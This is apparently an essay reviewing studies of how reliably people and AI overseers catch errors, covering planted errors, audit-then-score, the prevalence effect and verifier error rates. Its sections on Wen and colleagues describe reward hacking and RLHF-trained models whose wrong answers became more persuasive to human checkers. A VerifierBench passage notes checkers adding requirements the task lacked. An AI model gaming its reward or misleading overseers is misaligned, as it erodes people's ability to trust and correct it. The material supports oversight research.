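Grading a numerical answer takes no judgment, but an expert must still judge what the right number is. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. They rewrote the questions so that nearly every answer was a hard-to-guess number or short series of numbers, because a language model comparing formulas would have introduced errors of its own.

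During grading, several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not match the experts' solutions. The experts rechecked their work and found subtle errors in it. In every one of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Without the recheck, several right answers would have been labelled wrong, and an overseer that accepted them would have appeared to make mistakes.

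A match between two such numbers is stronger evidence than a mismatch, because separate calculations rarely produce the same wrong number. This holds only if the calculations are separate, and some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. A model and a reference solution could therefore share a mistake, which would go unnoticed because their answers would match.

An experimenter can sometimes avoid solving a problem by starting from the answer and building the problem from it. For example, multiplying two primes produces a factoring problem whose solution the experimenter already knows. The one problem that Astra failed was also built this way. Its author started from an equation and asked for the equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution involved some play on the terms in the question. Working backwards therefore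 gives a reliable label only if the question has no other good answer.

Formal proofs extend the method to much of mathematics, because a computer can check them step by step. But many important questions, such as whether an essay is accurate or a research plan is sound, have no answer that anyone can compute.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes later events show whether a judgment was right. *ESR Essentials*, a set of screening recommendations, explains that doctors conventionally count a breast cancer that appears between two screenings as one that the earlier screening missed.

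But an outcome does not show whether the overseer could have known better. *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening* describes 89 cancers that a three-dimensional form of mammography did not detect among 14,848 women. Reviewers re-examined the original images and judged that 22 cancers were real misses, 46 had not been visible, and 21 had shown only minimal signs. Counting all 89 as readers' mistakes would have quadrupled the number of misses. Even the reviewers may have been too harsh, because a faint mark is easier to see when you know that a cancer developed.

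An experimenter has to decide what the reference label should record. The patient's outcome is the better label for whether the patient had cancer, but a review of the image is better for whether the reader judged it well. The same choice arises when an overseer approves a sensible plan that later fails because of bad luck.

Outcomes also tend to be known for more of the accepted answers than the rejected ones. A company that builds only the designs its overseers approve will learn which of them fail, but not whether the rejected designs would have worked. It can therefore estimate how many accepted answers were wrong, but not how many right answers its overseers rejected.

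### Planting errors among real claims

Putting an error into a text is often easier than finding out whether the text already contains one. An experimenter can change a figure in a well-sourced sentence, confirm that the new figure is wrong, and see whether an overseer notices. If the experimenter hides the altered sentence among ordinary ones, it is a known-answer item. The overseer cannot give it special attention because they don't know which sentence was altered, and the experimenter does not need to know whether the other sentences are correct.

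*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how well specialists check research reports written by AI. These reports draw on many sources and can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. The overseers were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each wrote six research questions on subjects in which they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They judged 40 claims per report, mostly ones that were important to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. They knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that they had to pass these to receive full pay.

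Known-answer items made up 25% of each batch, with one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. The researchers made each unsupported claim by altering a real sentence from a report. They chose the alterations from a taxonomy of mistakes they had seen AI systems make, organized by stage of research.

- Errors in collecting evidence include invented sources and findings credited to the wrong study. One altered sentence swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil.
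- Errors in analysis include distorted numbers and confused causes. A sentence that put resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells became one per 300.
- Errors in generalising include dropped qualifications. A study had found that perseverance was among the factors associated with language learners' listening scores, and the altered sentence made it the primary factor.

For the supported items, the researchers picked narrow claims with explicit citations. A language model compared each claim with its source, and a person then confirmed the result. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts when they later saw how the researchers had made the items.

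Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the known-answer items. Because most of the items were unsupported, this score should be compared with that of an overseer that always answers "unsupported", rather than with the 50% expected from random guessing. Such an overseer would score 80% with four unsupported claims for every supported one, and 84% on the final test set, where 120 of the 143 known-answer items were planted errors.

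The comparison depends on how Huang and colleagues scored verdicts. A claim could be supported, contradicted or inconclusive. When they scored automatic checkers, they merged the last two into "unsupported". They do not state the rule for the specialists, but the specialists' interface also used "unsupported" as a category, which suggests the same rule. If they instead required the exact label, some of the specialists' errors came only from confusing "contradicted" with "inconclusive", and a constant verdict might score less than 84%.

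Under the two-way rule, the specialists' accuracy of 60.8% means 87 right verdicts and 56 wrong ones. Only 23 claims were supported, so at most 23 of the wrong verdicts can be rejections of supported claims. The specialists therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, a false acceptance rate of 28% to 47%. Their false rejection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Reporting the two rates separately would have removed this uncertainty, though 23 supported claims are too few to measure false rejections precisely.

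### Letting AI agents dispute the labels

Huang and colleagues concluded that experts' first verdicts were too unreliable to serve as permanent reference labels. They proposed audit-then-score, which keeps the labels open to revision. An AI agent judges every claim, and wherever it disagrees with the current label, it must submit evidence and an explanation. An auditor compares this with the reasons for the current label and changes the label if the agent has the stronger case. The researchers score the agent only after this audit.

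The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, each time with a more capable agent. They did not know how good the agents were. Their accuracy on the known-answer items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

Part of this rise could come from greater suspicion rather than better judgment. After the first audit, the specialists had 115 items right, still fewer than the 120 they would have got by rejecting everything. Suspicion alone is a weaker explanation for the final figure of 130, which requires right verdicts on at least 10 of the 23 supported claims.

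The table shows what happened in the first audit, with Huang and colleagues' percentages converted into numbers of items.

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Items | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 115 |

The agent was right on 104 items, so a specialist who always copied it would have gained 17 items over the original 87. The specialists gained 28, because they adopted most of the agent's corrections and rejected most of its mistakes. Copying the agent would therefore have produced about three fifths of the first round's gain, and the rest depended on the specialists' ability to choose between two opposing cases. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a post about the project, attributes the improvement to auditors having two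 concrete arguments to compare, whereas people who label from scratch first have to find the evidence.

The later gains seem to come more from better agents. In the first round, the specialist and the agent were both wrong on 16 items, so even an auditor who always chose the better answer would have had only 127 right. The final total of 130 therefore includes at least three items that both had first judged wrongly. Huang and colleagues also had the agents audit one another. The results were similar whether a weaker agent audited a stronger one or the reverse, which they take to mean that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does.

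The specialists returned to the same claims in every round, and some might have found their mistakes without any agent. The experiment has no control group that rechecked its verdicts alone for the same length of time, so it can't show how much of the gain came from taking another look.

Audit-then-score also misses mistakes that an agent shares with the expert, because the agent raises no dispute and the label stays wrong. The procedure may favour agents that helped to revise the labels. Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, served as the challenger in the last two rounds and then scored 83.4% with one underlying model and 87.2% with a newer one. The best of the other systems scored 69.1%. Taking part in the revision cannot explain the whole lead, since the agent from the first round scored only 68.8%. To limit drift in the labels, Huang and colleagues plan to keep monitoring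 the hidden items and to have experts re-audit the labels once more than 5% have changed.

Revising the labels took less time than creating them. The specialists spent about two thirds of their time on the first, unaided round. The number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 to 361 in the first audit and to 182 in the last.

### Planted errors in an AI overseer's own verdicts

Experimenters can also plant errors in the advice overseers receive. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system has misrated a teaching video. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's score and reasons for each quality and rated their agreement, also from 1 to 5. The researchers had secretly raised or lowered some of the system's scores by at least two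 points. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 26 planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch. If any higher rating counts as acceptance, their false acceptance rate was 56%. Their false rejection rate was 10%, since they gave a 1 or 2 to that share of the system's correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of −0.7, so the experts could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent but leaned strongly towards agreement. Experts who gave a 3 may have been expressing doubt rather than acceptance, so the 56% may overstate how often they believed the planted errors were correct.

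The experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. An overall catch rate therefore depends on which errors the experimenter plants, and the same experts could have scored 55% if every planted error had been four points off.

The labels for the supposedly correct scores were less certain than those for the planted errors. One researcher set the reference ratings after seeing the experts' ratings and the AI system's comments, and a score counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference. If the system persuaded this researcher of something false, an expert who rightly disagreed with the system would have been counted as raising a false alarm. Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with reference ratings based only on the experts' opinions before they saw the system's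 scores. The AUROC of 0.77, which measures how well the experts separated the supposedly correct scores from the planted errors, hardly changed.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that a viewer could recognise from the video itself, without outside knowledge. This makes the test fairer but also easier than real supervision. One video also contained a genuine error that took outside knowledge to recognise, because the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system detected it, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation when they rated the video on their own, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The 44% catch rate on planted errors is weak evidence of how often overseers would catch errors like this one.

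Planting an error can also leave signs that the sentence was altered. In two of the three altered sentences that Huang and colleagues print as examples, the original's web link is missing along with the correct fact. An overseer who noticed the missing link could reject the sentence without checking the claim. The supported items are narrow and explicitly cited, so they are probably easier to confirm than the broad claims, drawn from several sources, that make these reports hard to check.

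Even perfectly realistic errors can change how overseers behave, because people search better when there is more to find. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

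Professionals also miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. The session alone would have underestimated the miss rate in ordinary work by more than half.

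Errors were common in the material used to test AI oversight. In Huang and colleagues' test set, about 27% of the claims were unsupported before the researchers planted errors, and about 41% afterwards. Dong and colleagues had originally altered 34 of the 120 scores that their experts saw. If the prevalence effect applies to reading claims as it does to searching images, overseers will miss more errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, but neither study tested this. When nearly all answers are wrong, as in a search for mathematical discoveries, the effect could instead make overseers reject too many of the rare right answers.

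Planting extra targets can partly offset the effect. Airport security systems in many countries already add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

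The benefit applied only to the kind of target that was planted. When participants had to look for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they became better at finding real Ts but not real Os. Eye tracking in a similar experiment showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently planted target, and did not inspect more shapes. A test that plants mainly swapped citations might likewise train overseers to look for those, raising their catch rate without making them better at noticing, say, a false causal claim.

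Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, planted errors of any kind might help by keeping overseers alert. The practical benefit of planting errors is also uncertain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each case.

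These results mean that the planted errors in a measurement should be about as frequent as real ones and cover the same kinds of mistake. The experimenter should also avoid giving feedback during the test, since overseers who are told which items were planted can learn to recognize them.

### How many planted errors are enough?

An overseer that catches every planted error may still miss some real ones, because the sample is limited. Suppose the overseer misses a share p of errors, and whether it misses one is independent of whether it misses another. The chance that it catches all of n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

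(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If an overseer misses none of 26 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%. If they miss none of 300, it could be as high as 1%. A single miss raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Here n is the number of different errors, not the number of verdicts. Dong and colleagues collected 312 ratings of planted errors, but 12 people were judging the same 26 errors, so n is 26. If an error is hard to see, most of the 12 will miss it, so the ratings are far from independent. The limit also applies only to the kinds of errors that the experimenter planted. For example, a limit calculated from 300 wrong dates does not apply to how often an overseer misses invented sources.

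Getting a tight limit while keeping errors rare takes many hours of checking. If planted errors make up 1% of the work, an experimenter who wants 300 of them needs 30,000 items. At five minutes per item, checking them all takes 2,500 hours, whereas the whole DeepFact project took a little over 400 hours of experts' time. Planting errors more often avoids most of this work, but the overseers may then be unusually alert. An experimenter can estimate the effect of frequency by planting the same errors at two frequencies in a smaller study, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers.

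## Does an answer become harder to check because of the problem, its author or the overseer?

An overseer's error rates depend on the problem, the solver who wrote the answer and the overseer's skill. Ordinary test results mix these effects. For example, strong solvers write most of the right answers to hard problems, so when an overseer misjudges those answers, the cause could be the problems or the solvers. To separate the effects, an experimenter needs many overseers to check many solvers' answers to the same problems.

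Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined this question with 15 language models and 4,444 problems with known answers: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 exercises in reasoning from a text. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as both solver and overseer. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's solving difficulty by the average success rate across all 15 models. The overseers judged eight answers from each solver to each problem, half of them right where possible. The overseers saw the problem and the written solution but no answer key, and they explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

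These models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so we can infer little about current overseers from their error rates. The causes that Zhou and colleagues identified may stay relevant for longer than the error rates, and some newer studies provide evidence about them.

### Hard problems and false rejections

Harder problems led overseers to reject right answers more often in all three subject areas, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend. The mix of solvers cannot explain the rise in false rejections. Right answers to hard problems come mostly from strong solvers, whose right answers overseers accept slightly more often than weak solvers', so the mix should have made false rejections rarer on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a similar pattern in a checker that rejected far more right answers to hard problems than to easy ones.

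Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overseers often solving the problem themselves and comparing their result with the answer they are checking. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which have the same colour. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small solver got this right. GPT-4o, as overseer, agreed that two of the six outcomes were favourable, but then calculated the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

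A short calculation shows why this habit would affect mainly one kind of error. Suppose an overseer accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let s be the chance that the overseer solves the problem, and m the chance that the overseer and the solver give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

TPR = s

FAR = (1 − s) · m

If a question has k options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, m is 1/(k − 1). With open-ended answers, such as numbers, m is close to zero if the two make unrelated mistakes. The table gives the resulting error rates for a problem the overseer solves 80% of the time and one it solves 20% of the time.

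| Possible answers | Right rejected (s = 80%) | Wrong accepted (s = 80%) | Right rejected (s = 20%) | Wrong accepted (s = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 20% | about 0% | 80% | about 0% |
| Ten options | 20% | 2% | 80% | 9% |
| Three options | 20% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Two options | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

With open-ended answers, the harder problem quadruples false rejections and leaves false acceptances near zero. With three options, an overseer that solves the problem 20% of the time has a balanced accuracy of 40%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on the hardest reasoning exercises, many of which have three or four options, and explain them this way.

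GPT-4o's mistakes in solving the problems account for only some of its false rejections. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for these mistakes in GPT-4o's written reasoning. It found them in the reasoning for 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems, a larger share than on easier problems.

Some false rejections may not be mistakes by the overseer. The reference labels cover only the final answer, but overseers were instructed to look for any error in the response. A solver can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially on a multiple-choice question, and an overseer that objects to the reasoning is then counted as falsely rejecting a right answer. Such answers probably make up a larger share of the right answers to hard problems, so they would produce the same trend of more false rejections on harder problems.

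According to the premises of one printed example, platypuses are mammals without teeth, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The expected answer is "Uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out that a mammal is also a reptile. The solver answered "Uncertain", but only after arguing that the conclusion contradicts the premises. The overseer rejected this and said the answer should be "No". Only 12% of all attempts at this problem gave the expected answer, so it counts as one of the hardest, though much of its difficulty comes from an unstated convention about what one may assume.

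### Skilled solvers and false acceptances

The solver's skill mainly affected how often overseers accepted wrong answers. To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer to each problem from every solver. On mathematics problems, the overseer Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the overseers tended to accept more wrong answers from stronger solvers in all three subject areas. They accepted right answers only slightly more often when the solver was stronger.

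An overseer that relied entirely on comparing answers would accept very few wrong answers to mathematics problems, because two solvers with unrelated mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong number. An overseer that accepts 83% of them must often be following the solver's argument and finding it plausible, unless the two models make the same mistakes.

Weak solvers' arguments are often visibly implausible. In one problem, Paul and Jesse each pick a random number from the first six primes, and the solver has to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of them picks 2, but later counted this case among the even sums and concluded that the probability was 1. An overseer can reject that answer without knowing that the right one is 13/18. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, elementary mistakes and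 missing final answers, and found these flaws less often the stronger the solver was. Strong solvers more often overlook something early, such as one of several cases, and then reason consistently from there, so the overseer has to think of what is missing to catch the error.

Part of the difference may come from mistakes in the answer keys used by Zhou and colleagues. Such mistakes would inflate the false acceptance rate most for the strongest solvers, because their answers are the most likely to be correct when the key marks them wrong.

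If the false acceptance rate depends on the solver's skill, an overseer can make a weaker solver more useful than a stronger one. Suppose the weaker solver is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 70%, and the overseer accepts 90% of right answers from both. If it also accepts 32% of the weaker solver's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger one's, about 81% of the answers it accepts from the weaker solver are right, compared with 72% from the stronger one. Zhou and colleagues report less dramatic results. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B differed in accuracy by 10.3 percentage points overall and by 2.5 points among the answers that GPT-4o accepted.

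A newer test with false references suggests that wrong answers by capable models are still relatively hard to catch. *HALLMARK* (2026) measures how well three models, acting as overseers, detect citations of papers that do not exist or have altered details. The false citations written by GPT-5.1 were the hardest for all three overseers, including GPT-5.1 itself, and they caught between 66% and 73% of them. The test supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, because it varied how the false citations were produced rather than how skilled their author was, and it included only 90 by GPT-5.1.

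### The overseer's own ability

Models that solve more problems also tend to judge answers better. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average over all problems, an overseer's balanced accuracy rose almost in proportion to its success rate as a solver. But the relationship depended on how hard the problems were, as these examples from mathematics show.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Overseer | Own success rate | Balanced accuracy |
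|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | about 40% | about 70% |
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen3-32B | about 60% | about 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | a weaker model | about 50% | about 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Qwen3-32B | about 80% | about 75% |

On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better solvers were reliably better overseers, but on hard problems, additional solving ability barely improved their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an overseer's verdicts improve only after it reaches a minimum level of solving ability, and that none of these models reached that level on the hardest problems. If so, stronger models would be better overseers on the same problems.

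Nearly all overseers can solve the easiest problems, so solving ability doesn't distinguish between them there. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all problems on which more than 90% of attempts succeeded, yet their balanced accuracies at judging solutions differed by about ten percentage points. Being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to find the mistake in someone else's solution. An overseer may know the right method but miss the mistake in a wrong solution that uses a different one.

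These results make it harder to tell whether a false rejection is due to the problem or the overseer. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models that served as overseers solved it, so a "hard" problem in their data is one that the overseers usually can't solve. If overseers reject right answers because they make mistakes when solving the problem themselves, its difficulty affects their verdicts through their ability to solve it, and a more capable overseer would find the same answer easy to accept. Separating the two effects would require comparing problems of equal average difficulty, some of which a given overseer can solve and some of which it can't.

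Overseers also differ in how often they accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi describe tests where the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The author's skill can't explain these acceptances, and an overseer could see that the answers were empty without solving the problems.

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Like the other overseers, these models rejected more right answers on harder problems and accepted more wrong answers from stronger solvers. But they also rejected more wrong answers on easier problems, which the other overseers did not. This may be because a reasoning model is more likely to work through the problem itself and less likely to follow the solver's argument.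 For an overseer that compares answers, the false acceptance rate is (1 − s) · m, which falls as s rises.

The same formula shows why an overseer should not resemble the solver too closely. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, m is large, and the overseer confirms wrong answers that it would have given too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that overseers accept more wrong answers when their own solutions are similar to the solver's. Filtering a model's answers helped less when the overseer was the same model or from the same family than when it came from a different family. Additional training in reasoning made this worse.

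The knowledge an overseer needs also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defended its answer while another challenged it. The challenger could find contradictions and invalid steps without expertise in the subject. It was much worse at exposing a wrong answer that came from a confident false belief, because choosing the right question required knowledge of the subject. This fits the finding in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that overseers help more with mathematics and logic than with questions that require recalling facts.

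Newer models sometimes also err on the side of rejection. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs that check solutions to a task. In all 36 combinations of model and settings, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, often because the model had added a requirement that the task did not contain. This resembles GPT-4o's mistake with the coloured balls, where the overseer also judged the solver against its own wrong idea of a correct answer.

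### Do models check their own proofs better than they write them?

If solvers could catch their own mistakes afterwards, overseers would not need to be more capable than solvers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on proofs for 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which have no short final answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 proofs with a total of 1,860 steps. Mathematicians labelled every step, spending an average of 90 minutes grading each proof and another 63 minutes reviewing the labels. They judged 58% of the steps correct.

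Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own proofs. For nearly all the proofs, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that overseers may not have to match the best solvers.

The comparison sets a low bar. If a share x of the steps is right, the share that an overseer judges correctly is

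x · TPR + (1 − x) · TNR.

An overseer that accepts every step has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the share of steps it judges correctly is x, the share that are right. An overseer scores higher than this if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Llama-3.3-70B, another model that Pandit and colleagues tested, accepted 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones. It therefore judged about 61% of all steps correctly, which is more than the 58% that were right, so by this standard checking was easier than solving even though the model missed nine out of ten errors.

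The result also depends on how good the solver is. Over the whole dataset, GPT-5 accepted 94% of right steps and rejected 79% of wrong ones, so it judged about 88% of steps correctly. If 95% of the steps were right and GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, it would judge just under 94% correctly, and checking would seem harder than solving even though the overseer had not changed.

The two percentages also measure different things. Tossing a coin is enough to judge half of the steps correctly, but not to write half of a competition proof. The grading rules help the overseer too, because a step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. An overseer that finds the first mistake can therefore reject everything that depends on it. Finding that mistake is harder than one would expect from the score for individual steps. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified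 it in 63% of the flawed proofs.

The comparison shows that these models' verdicts on their own proofs contained some information about where the mistakes were. Measuring how much requires separate error rates for wrong and right steps. Across the whole set, GPT-5 missed 21% of the wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 56%, though both rejected few of the right ones.

Although the problems were very hard, these overseers mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that hard problems mainly cause false rejections. The form of the answers may explain the difference. When the answer is a number, an overseer can work out its own and reject any that differs. It can't check a proof by comparison in this way, because a correct proof may take a different route from its own. It has to read and judge each step, and a weak overseer tends to accept steps it can't follow.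 ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, accepted a step that claimed an equation for all inputs but proved it for only one.

The author's skill had a similar effect in both studies. All three models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more often than errors by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed its own errors more often than the others'. This may be because Gemini's errors were harder to see, rather than because models are blind to their own mistakes, since GPT-5 also missed Gemini's errors more often than Claude's or its own.

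### People and persuasive solvers

People can also find some authors' wrong answers harder to reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a solver's mistakes more convincing. The study used small models that are now long outdated, but few others have measured people's errors on answers from the same model before and after such training.

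Wen and colleagues took models of 7 billion parameters that they had already trained on examples and trained them further with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. For the reading task they used two reward models, which predict human ratings. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers to such questions, and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had found that people who check programs write about two or three simple tests themselves.

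The overseers were 35 freelancers for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students for the programming task. Wen and colleagues had tested more people and dropped those who were careless or, in the reading task, agreed blindly with the model. Overseers had 3 minutes to judge an answer with access to the passage, or 10 minutes to judge a program that they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after the additional training, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was right on a five-point scale, and a rating above 50% counted as acceptance.

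| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False acceptance rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The overseers put in at least as much effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

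Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the difficulty of the questions the same. Otherwise, the false acceptance rate could rise even if no answer had become more convincing. For example, if the model learned to answer all the easy questions, its remaining mistakes would be on hard ones, where overseers might accept more wrong answers anyway.

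The reading task allows an even closer comparison. Each question had only two options, so a model that was wrong both before and after training chose the same wrong option each time, and only its argument changed. Before training, the model might defend one option and then drift into supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and people found the invented or selectively chosen evidence in them more convincing.

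The programming comparison controls for the problem but not for the error, since the two wrong programs may contain different bugs. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's program still passed every test the overseer wrote, whereas the original model's had an error that was easy to spot.

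For each setup, Wen and colleagues deliberately selected only about 100 questions that the model got wrong both times. If one person judged each answer, the rise of 24.1 points could plausibly be from 11 to 38 points, and the rise of 18.3 points from 5 to 32. The sizes of the rises are therefore uncertain, but their direction is fairly certain, particularly since all three setups agree.

### What a corrected rerun changes

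Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the explanation for this rise. Their post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in the blog track of the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, attributes much of the reported behaviour to what they consider major bugs in the training code.

The code cut off the passages after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could not check the argument against the passage. When the model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, the model has little to gain from accuracy but can still earn more reward by sounding right. The programming setup had a milder version of this problem, because the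 code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. Using the original code, they reproduced the original reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. The trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. The researchers then gave both the solver and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and told the solver to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

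When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Either the new model or the new instructions must have removed it, but they did not test which. They defined reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. This excludes a solver whose accuracy stays flat while its wrong answers become more persuasive, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

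Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read a long passage. This is reasonable to study, and hurried raters are common. But they did not mention these limits in the paper, and a person who skims a passage still has more information than a reward model that is never given it. The limits on the solver are harder to defend, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it is questioned on.

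The rerun therefore undermines the claim that ordinary training on human feedback made the solver misleading. In the one setup that Chandna and colleagues corrected, training made the solver much more accurate. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the other reading setup, which had the same flaws and produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but question how strong that incentive is in a realistic setup.

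They also did not repeat the tests with people, and their criticism largely does not affect those measurements. The human overseers had the whole passage. They judged two arguments for the same wrong option, under the same time limit and without knowing where either came from, and they accepted the later arguments much more often. The later arguments were harder for these people to reject, however the solver came to write them. The size of the effect may not carry over to other solvers, because a model that has seen only the start of a passage has to invent most of its evidence, and people with three minutes have little chance to look for it in the text. Testing whether realistic training has the same effect would require showing people the wrong answers from before and after a corrected training run.

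## How long does checking take, and what does the time show?

An overseer may finish checking quickly because the answer was easy to judge, because they were careless or because they gave up. They may take longer because the answer was hard or because they were thorough. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, people spent as long on the model's answers after it was trained as before, but accepted many more of the wrong ones.

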